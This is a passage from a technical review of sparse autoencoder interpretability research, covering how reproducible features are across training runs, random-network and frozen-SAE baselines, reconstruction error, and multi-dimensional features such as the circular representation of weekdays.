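Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one run, with decoder direction $d_i$, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a match:

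$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The average was about 0.75. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller, separate group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it has a match in at most 5%. By these definitions, 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable.

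An average of 0.75 means two runs share about 75% of their latents, far more than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Their test was stricter, since it also compared encoder weights, and they used a different model and a dictionary twice as large.

To see how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents by setting them to zero and measured the effect. Because stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18%, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still had much less effect, both on the SAE's reconstruction and on GPT-2's ability to predict the next token from that reconstruction. This may partly explain why they are unstable. Training adjusts a direction according to how much error it removes, so it barely adjusts directions that have little effect on the error.

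Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one on "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100. Much of the evidence about absorption and composed latents comes from spelling, so it may describe an unusually unstable part of the dictionary.

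Larger dictionaries agreed less across runs in some cases and more in others. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47%. In Gemma 2 2B, it stayed below 5% at every layer and size tested. The number of stable latents can grow even where their share falls. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the stable share fell from 44.7% to 43.2% between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, but the number of stable latents rose from about 7,300 to 28,300. If stable latents approximate atoms, larger dictionaries may be finding more atoms while also adding more seed-dependent latents.

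### The same region, different directions

An unstable latent may have no match in another run even though the other run represents the same information. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be perpendicular directions of length one in the first run. The vector

$$\frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3}{\sqrt3}$$

lies entirely within the space they span, but its cosine similarity with each of them is only 0.577, so it counts as unmatched. Three directions can all fail in this way. Suppose the second run learns

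$$b_1 = \tfrac13(2a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3), \quad b_2 = \tfrac13(2a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3), \quad b_3 = \tfrac13(-a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3).$$

These are also perpendicular and of length one, and they span the same space. But no similarity between an $a$ and a $b$ exceeds 0.667, so the two runs share no latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared regions of this kind. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable directions occupy, using the effective rank,

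$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions. If the directions spread evenly over $r$ dimensions, the effective rank is $r$. For unstable latents it was 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. The leading dimensions of the unstable latents in one run also accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for its own.

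The region is therefore repeatable, but it isn't small, since an effective rank of 59 to 65% is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. All the runs also trained on identical activations, so we should expect them to share some region even if each SAE's directions within it were arbitrary.

When several sets of directions span the same space, sparsity should normally help determine which set an SAE learns. If only $a_1$ is active, the first run needs one latent to represent it, while the second needs all three, one with a negative coefficient. This is harder when many features share a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that lay in one plane, and made each input by adding eight features. Across runs, the latents for the 80 features reappeared almost every time, while those for the 20 reappeared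 about a quarter of the time.

Disagreement between runs is therefore weak evidence against atoms, because these data had definite atoms and the runs still disagreed about some of them. The learned latents must have bunched together or mixed in directions from outside the plane, because 20 latents spread around the plane would have matched nearly every direction in it. At a threshold of 0.7, each latent matches every direction within about 46 degrees on either side, or a quarter of the circle.

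The true directions were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which only one unstable latent was active, and added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution. They then clustered the results, and the cluster centres were closer to the 20 true directions than the SAE's own latents were. But the method requires knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the new directions did not improve reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues present the simulation as one way instability can arise, and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

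Song and colleagues found another source of disagreement between runs when they gave SAEs 160 latents to learn 80 artificial features. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true ones, but only 0.77 with those of other runs. Part of this gap arises because the first average covers only the 80 best-matched latents, while the second also includes the surplus ones. An SAE can therefore learn nearly all the true features and still match poorly with one from another run.

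### What it costs to make runs agree

Some SAE designs learn much more repeatable features than others, though they usually reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs at the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, and Hierarchical Top-k SAEs are trained to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

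| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical Top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Earlier work had also found that SAEs trained with the original sparsity penalty give repeatable results. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes training as robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with the penalty than with Top-k. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia, where SAEs with the penalty had many rarely active latents that matched poorly between runs.

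The penalty may help by breaking ties. In a strict hierarchy such as "animal" and "dog", the Top-k loss does not fully determine the direction for "dog", so different seeds can learn different ones. The penalty narrows the choice, but it can favour a composed latent. Raising $k$, the number of active latents, poses a similar problem. Peng and colleagues suggest it so that composed latents can separate, but it made the latents in the Top-k SAEs here less repeatable.

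Nelson and colleagues tried three changes, guided by their theorem on when two SAEs must agree. They allowed negative activations, then added a penalty for overlap between directions that are active together, then replaced the encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. On artificial data with unrelated feature directions, repeated runs with all three changes found almost identical directions, with an average similarity of 0.999 between matched directions.

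On Pythia-160M, allowing negative activations increased agreement the most, raising the average similarity from 0.813 to 0.873. With 40 latents active in each run, the number shared by the two runs rose from roughly 23 to 31. The squared reconstruction error also rose, from 0.166 to 0.177. Adding the overlap penalty lowered the average similarity slightly, to 0.858. The five-step encoder had the lowest error, 0.148, but its average similarity of 0.797 was below that of an ordinary Top-k SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, and they do not claim that their SAEs recover the model's true features.

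A more direct approach is to restrict which directions an SAE can learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this for image models in *Archetypal SAE*. They grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with a small deviation allowed. For the model DINOv2, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.542 to 0.927, while the share of variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

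Some of this agreement comes from how the runs are initialized. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. The highest similarity between two directions within a dictionary also rose, from 0.728 to 0.973, which makes it harder to tell from an activation which of the two is present. But on collages of known objects, the method's best latent for each object detected its presence with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for a Top-k SAE. It is unclear whether the method would work for language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs trained on text.

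Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from many ordinary runs. They removed near-duplicates, selected the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It did slightly better on two standard tests of interpretability and slightly worse on two tests of how precisely researchers can remove a concept. The main drawback is having to train all the source SAEs.

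The brief training started from a repeatable dictionary but also made some of the selected latents less likely to reappear in other runs. This suggests that the less repeatable directions are useful for reconstruction. In a separate experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to directions along which activations vary little. This also reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

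### Does more training data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching latents rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9% for BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the Top-k limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each one. For SAEs with the original ReLU design, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Results for Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M followed the same pattern.

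Reconstruction improved much sooner. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved Gemma's predictions nearly as well as SAEs trained on 100 times as much data. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct about equally well and have almost no closely matching latents, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right units.

Ghosh and colleagues compared each shorter run with a single long one, so these figures do not show how much two full-length runs would agree. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs of matching latents that Ghosh and colleagues list, both latents have the same index number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent starting weights. If the runs did share starting weights, SAEs with different seeds might agree even less.

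More data probably won't remove the disagreement between runs entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their Top-k SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge on the same features, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. Whether the best solution is unique is part of the dispute about atoms.

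### What agreement proves

Repeated training runs can find the same features because they share a bias. In Peng and colleagues' example of cats and dogs, every successful run with only two latents would learn "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", neither of which is atomic.

Something similar may have happened in GPT-2. Nearly all the latents that Leask and colleagues studied had a match in another dictionary of the same size, yet their meta-SAE broke many latents into shared parts. If those parts are real, many latents are repeatable even though they are made of smaller parts. Song and colleagues also treat agreement between runs as only a first requirement for canonical units, one that should be met before asking whether the units are atomic or complete.

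Still, agreement between runs depends on some structure that the model learned from text, as well as on the training method. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, few of the latents were stable. Many still received convincing descriptions, so a latent that is easy to describe may not be repeatable.

Agreement between seeds is also a weaker test than agreement between different collections of text. Principal component analysis normally gives the same directions on the same activations, so it would pass the seed test almost perfectly. But few of its directions matched when Peng and colleagues changed the text.

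## Do the features describe the model or only the statistics of its text?

Gerasimov and colleagues obtained convincing descriptions for latents in an untrained GPT-2, which raises the worry that features may reflect the statistics of text rather than the model's computation. Words recur, and some tend to appear together, so a method that looks for sparse patterns may find them in almost any encoding of text. A latent that fires on the word "papers" could be a variable the model computes with, or it could just reflect a common word in the input.

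### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had every weight replaced by noise with the same mean and variance. Others kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

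To score a latent, a language model described it using examples that strongly activated it, then used the description to judge whether the latent had fired on marked tokens in passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for random networks overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar for the random and trained networks. The gap between them was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

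The range of tokens that activated each latent did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured it by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, but in random networks it stayed low. One latent in an untrained network fired on "trainers", whether these were tennis coaches or running shoes. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

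Random networks may produce interpretable latents because they preserve structure in their input. If the input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions change, but the list of active features, $z$, stays the same. An SAE could therefore find sensible latents for individual words in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network made unstructured noise easier to represent sparsely, so some of the apparent structure may come from the network's architecture.

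These results cast more doubt on the scores as evidence of learned features than on the features themselves. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn.

Board games provide a clearer test because researchers know the state of the board. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a transformer that had learned chess from game transcripts. On a measure of how well single latents identified properties of the board, these SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on a random network. When researchers rebuilt the board from highly precise latents, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. The SAEs had found something the model learned, but they had also missed a lot, since linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98 on both tests.

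### SAEs that barely learn

Another control uses a trained model but prevents part of the SAE from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions. One fixes the decoder directions at random values, another fixes the encoder weights at random values, and the third, called "soft-frozen", keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

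The table gives results for SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active at a time. Probing measures how accurately a classifier detects concepts such as language or sentiment using only the best one or five latents. Editing measures whether swapping latent values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo changes a chosen attribute without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
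|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

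The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ the direction of a feature, perpendicular to $r$. The direction

$$d = 0.8r + 0.6f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. That is far above chance, so the latent could have learned a lot about the feature. Its encoder was free to learn exactly when to fire. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

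Still, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature falls below the usual threshold for a match. Korznikov and colleagues also tried requiring a similarity of at least 0.95 with the random start, which limits the similarity with $f$ to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681. The claim about atoms requires an SAE to find the right directions, and good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence for it.

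Korznikov and colleagues found the same gap between performance and recovery in artificial data. They generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the Top-k SAE recovered 43%. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that common features will be recovered first, but this experiment shows how many features can be missing when reconstruction looks reasonable.

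Some of the tests are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations from SAEBench. Two of them, which measure whether removing selected latents affects one concept without affecting others, gave lower scores at some settings as training progressed. Shi and colleagues report that on one of these two evaluations, an ideal SAE built from the true features of artificial data ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Single-latent probing is more reliable, but Chanin found that scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be trusted. In the table, the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.029, although those scores are averages over three runs.

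A more demanding test did distinguish trained directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-2 must identify the indirect object of a sentence. Researchers tried to reproduce the effect of changing the names in the prompt by editing only a few latents, and SAEs with random decoder directions did much worse than trained SAEs.

### Could clustering do as well?

K-means clustering, which represents each activation by the centre of its cluster, is like an SAE with a single active latent. If k-means reconstructed activations as well as an SAE, good reconstruction would be poor evidence that activations are sums of features.

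An informal comparison on Pythia-70M tested k-means clustering against SAEs, using as many clusters as the SAEs had latents (about 4,000 or 16,000). Clustering first appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched. Other researchers had trouble reproducing this because the comparison had used a different definition of explained variance. After the correction, clustering explained 72 to 87%, which was comparable to SAEs of the original design, but better SAEs often exceeded 90%. The researcher who ran the comparison considered the corrected result neutral. In a replication on GPT-2, clustering explained about 87% and an SAE with 32 active latents explained 95%.

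Many clusters also looked interpretable at a glance, so a tidy set of examples is not evidence that the model adds separate features together. Clustering needs separate clusters for French text about tennis and French text about cooking, so it represents combinations inefficiently. An SAE can use the same French latent for both. SAEs reconstruct activations better than clusters do, which suggests that this reuse helps, although SAEs can also use many more numbers to describe each activation.

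### Changing the model's behaviour

Steering adds a latent's direction to the activations, and ablation removes it. If either has a specific effect on the output, the latent probably reflects something the model uses.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) shows that dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, reflect a property of the model's activations. They are hard to interpret and look like training artefacts, so Sun and colleagues tested whether they depend on the activations. They removed the space spanned by these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents than an SAE trained after removing the space spanned by an equal number of other latents.

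This doesn't show that the model uses them, so Sun and colleagues also tested their effects. One latent lay mostly along directions that have little direct influence on which token the model predicts. Removing information along its direction changed the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is. The effect shrank when they held the scaling in the final normalisation step constant. This suggests that the model uses the direction to control its confidence through that step.

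Other dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and their meaning depended on the context. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering towards one latent often moved the continuation towards the topic associated with it in that text. For the pairs that steered best, a language model judge found 2 to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The model seems to use these directions, but no single description of their content fits every context.

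A large effect can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few unusually large values place 70 to 99.9% of the activation variance along one direction, the first principal component. Several latents can share the job of reconstructing it. Suppose that this direction is $(1,0)$, and that an SAE has the latents

$$d_1 = (0.6,\, 0.8), \qquad d_2 = (0.6,\, -0.8).$$

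The activation $(12, 0)$ equals $10d_1 + 10d_2$. Removing the $d_1$ term leaves $(6, -8)$, which halves the first coordinate and adds a large second coordinate that the original activation didn't have. The model may perform much worse as a result, even though $d_1$ didn't represent anything separate.

In five models, 44 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. Unstable latents usually have weak effects, but the ones that divide up this direction, only about 1% of the dictionary, are an exception. In four models that Delisle and Tan examined, removing only the parts of the top latents perpendicular to the main direction did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latents.

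Adding a small penalty on activation values to a Top-k SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of these important latents that matched between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In the example, the two latents have a total activation of 20, while a single latent along $(1,0)$ would have an activation of only 12.

### Can an intervention show that a latent is an atom?

If latents correspond to separate variables in the model, we might expect their effects to add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by removing different subsets of the 16 most active latents on each prompt. They measured how well the sum of the latents' individual effects predicted the effect of removing them together. For comparison, they randomly rotated the latents' contributions, which kept their total and the space they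 spanned the same.

The SAE's latents gave more additive effects than the rotated directions in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, adding individual effects left 2.2% of the variation unexplained with the SAE's latents and 12.0% with the rotated directions. This is evidence that the specific directions matter in the model's computation, not just the space they span. But some interactions always remained, and including the effects of pairs improved predictions in every case.

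Additive effects do not show that latents are atoms, because if the effects of "blue" and "square" add to those of all other features, the effect of a combined "blue square" latent will too. Random rotations are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. Another sparse dictionary, such as one with more composed latents, would be harder.

Splitting a latent into parts with different effects doesn't prove that it is composed either. Suppose that later layers read an Einstein direction $d$ in two ways. One uses weights $w_1$ to make "physics" more likely, and the other uses weights $w_2$ to make "German" more likely. Unless $w_1$ and $w_2$ are parallel, we can always write

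$$d = p + q, \qquad w_1 \cdot q = 0, \qquad w_2 \cdot p = 0.$$

Adding $p$ then affects only "physics", and adding $q$ affects only "German". This can happen even if the model never represents $p$ without $q$. To show that $d$ is composed, we would also need evidence that the model represents each part without the other on ordinary text. The selective edits to GPT-2's Tokyo latent are better evidence than this example, because the meta-SAE learned the parts from the directions of many latents, without using their effects.

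Failing to find a split is also inconclusive, because a researcher can test only some of the possible splits. Interventions are therefore most useful for showing that a model uses a direction. They can help show that a latent is composed if we already have good candidates for its parts, but they can't easily show that a latent is atomic.

### How much do SAEs leave out?

A complete set of features should let the model work normally when its activations are replaced by their reconstructions. Researchers often report the "loss recovered", which compares the model's prediction loss with the SAE inserted, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, with the loss of the intact model and the loss after setting the activations to zero:

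$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

If these losses are 3, 2 and 13, the SAE recovers 10/11, or 91%. But a rise in loss from 2 to 3 means that the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The score is high mainly because destroying a whole layer raises the loss so much. If it raised the loss to 24 instead of 13, the same SAE would score 95%.

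Another measure is how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. An early estimate for the best reported SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4, was about 10% of the original model's training compute. For most other SAEs, the same source gave a guess of 1% to 10%. These figures were rough extrapolations from scaling curves, and they predate many of the SAE designs in use now.

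More recent results show that explained variance can also be too flattering. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along one direction that the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is larger than the reported figure by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 97% of the variance lay along one direction, so measuring error only on the remaining variance multiplies the reported error by about 33. Their GPT-2 SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variance but left about 14% of the remainder unexplained. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total but left 33% of the remainder unexplained. Across models, the unexplained share outside the main direction ranged from 12 to 33%. These SAEs were fairly small, with four latents per dimension. The correction is much smaller for some published SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2,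 the corrected error is about 2.1 times the reported error. The clustering results for GPT-2 may also be overstated if they included the main direction.

The parts of a model's vectors that contain the most variance are not always the parts that most affect its output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. The first part was a sparse combination of directions that influence which words the model is likely to produce, and it contained 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. In another case, an SAE had used 593 latents for a high-variance direction that had no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

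### What is in the remainder?

If an SAE is missing some linear features, part of its error should be a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found that linear predictions of the error had an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even more predictable, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger SAEs tended to have high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

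Some of the structure in the SAEs' error can be learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only. These SAEs left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and the remaining error was harder to predict linearly. This could be because general dictionaries lack many of the rarer features, or because clinical text has fewer patterns to learn.

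Larger dictionaries may not remove the error completely. For SAEs at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317},$$

where $m$ is the dictionary size. This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and never falls below 18.6%. They suggest that activations may include a dense component that no sparse dictionary can capture, in addition to missing features and errors introduced by the SAE. But the floor is an extrapolation from one family of SAEs at a particular layer, so a different training method might get below it.

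## Are some features irreducibly multi-dimensional?

An SAE reconstructs activations from single directions, so it may split features that need more than one. For example, the smallest meaningful unit for the day of the week may be a plane in which the seven days lie on a circle. A latent for Tuesday would then be only part of that unit, even if it had a clear label and appeared in every training run.

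### When a feature counts as reducible

Any group of features can look multi-dimensional if a researcher plots them together, so the claim needs a definition that rules out mere collections. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, supply one. A feature with $d$ dimensions gives $d$ numbers for each input on which it is active. Rotate and shift those numbers, then divide them into two groups, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if, for some choice of rotation, shift and division, their joint distribution has one of two forms:

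$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a,b) = w\,q(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,r(a,b).$$

In the first case the feature is separable, because $a$ and $b$ are independent. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example. In the second case the feature is a mixture. The factor $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, where only $a$ remains. The two distributions $q$ and $r$ do not overlap. Their example is dog breed, where each breed has its own axis and only one is active at a time.

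A "mixture" in this definition consists of parts that occur on different inputs, so it is several features that someone has grouped. Critics of atoms use the word in nearly the opposite sense, to describe a composed latent that blends parts present together.

Real activations are never exactly separable or exactly a mixture, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come to each. The first score is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, which is zero for a separable feature. The second is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around a straight line, which is high for a mixture. The weekday feature they found in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits on the first and 0.475 on the second. Seven equally common points spaced evenly on a circle would score 0.29 on the second, because a line can pass through at most two of the seven. The real points are therefore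 more mixture-like than a perfect circle, though less so than most of the groups Engels and colleagues examined.

Whether a feature meets the definition depends on the text as well as the model. The latitudes and longitudes of cities are not quite independent, because cities are on land and land is unevenly spread. A map of cities could therefore count as irreducible even if the model computed the two coordinates separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and involves no intervention on the model.

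### Seven points on a circle

Number the days from Monday, $k = 0$, to Sunday, $k = 6$, and place day $k$ at an angle of $360k/7$ degrees. Adding $n$ days is then a rotation by $n$ steps of about 51.4 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi(k+n)}{7}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi(k+n)}{7}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7} & -\sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7} & \cos\frac{2\pi n}{7}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\end{pmatrix}.$$

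With the days of the week spaced evenly around a circle and Monday at 0 degrees, Friday is at 205.7 degrees. Moving forward five days adds 257.1 degrees, for a total of 462.9. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9 degrees, which is Wednesday, so the calculation needs no special rule for passing Sunday.

An SAE could describe these points with seven latents, one per day, of which exactly one is active at a time, or with two coordinates. The second dictionary is smaller, but both coordinates are nonzero for every day except Monday, and some are negative, which a standard SAE does not allow. Even if negative values were allowed, the absolute values of the two coordinates would sum to 1.27 on average, compared with 1 for the single active latent. Both the original sparsity penalty and a limit on active latents therefore favour seven latents. We should expect an SAE to learn a Tuesday latent whether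 or not the model uses a circle, so finding one is poor evidence that Tuesday is an atom.

Engels and colleagues looked for circles by grouping latents whose decoder directions were similar and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B they found days and months. Each circle was a slice of something closer to a cone, because a further dimension represented how strongly the feature was present. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable examples. Such features may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, or the method may miss them.

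### Moving the day inside the model

A model could also add days without using the circle, by looking up the answer for each combination. To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 of the weekday questions right, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can represent the days in a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

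They then trained a linear probe to find the circle in the activations for the day named in the question. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the question.

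The plane found by grouping SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day within that plane gave the new answer a score 2.01 higher than the old one on average, making it about seven times as probable. The probe gave a difference of 2.58. But when Engels and colleagues applied both at layer 6, the SAE plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the probe trained at layer 8 had almost no effect. The SAE plane was apparently more stable than the probe's, although no single latent represented it.

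These interventions show that the circle contains enough information to determine the answer, but not that the model computes the answer by rotation. Every replacement in the main test was one of the seven real days, so a model that recognised seven separate positions and looked up the answer would also pass. Engels and colleagues also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. That is consistent with rotation, but also with a lookup that starts by finding the nearest day.

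The points between the days are more informative, but the evidence about them conflicts. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day lay closer to the day before, and "very late" closer to the day after, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a 2026 study by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, found that moving an activation from Wednesday to Thursday changed the output probabilities smoothly. However, blending two separate states could also produce a smooth change.

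*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) supports the view that the weekdays are separate states. It fitted a closed curve through the seven weekday positions and found that the model was more sensitive to changes at points between the days than at the days themselves, in a pattern that repeated seven times around the curve. Earlier work suggests that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where sensitivity is low, so the points between days probably don't represent meaningful times. The paper acknowledges that the result may depend on how the curve was drawn. The result also leaves open whether the model adds days by rotation, because adding whole days only moves between the seven weekday positions.

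### How SAEs break up curved surfaces

Weekdays take only seven values, but temperature, age and colour vary continuously. Bhalla and colleagues therefore generalise the linear representation hypothesis. They suppose that an activation is a sum of a few points, each from its own low-dimensional curve or surface, which they call a manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, their hypothesis reduces to the linear one.

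An SAE can capture a whole manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that are active at every point and act as coordinates. Or it can tile the manifold, using different latents for different regions. In the extreme form of tiling, called shattering, each latent covers its own region with hardly any overlap. In a less clear-cut form, called dilution, many latents overlap, but no small group captures the whole manifold.

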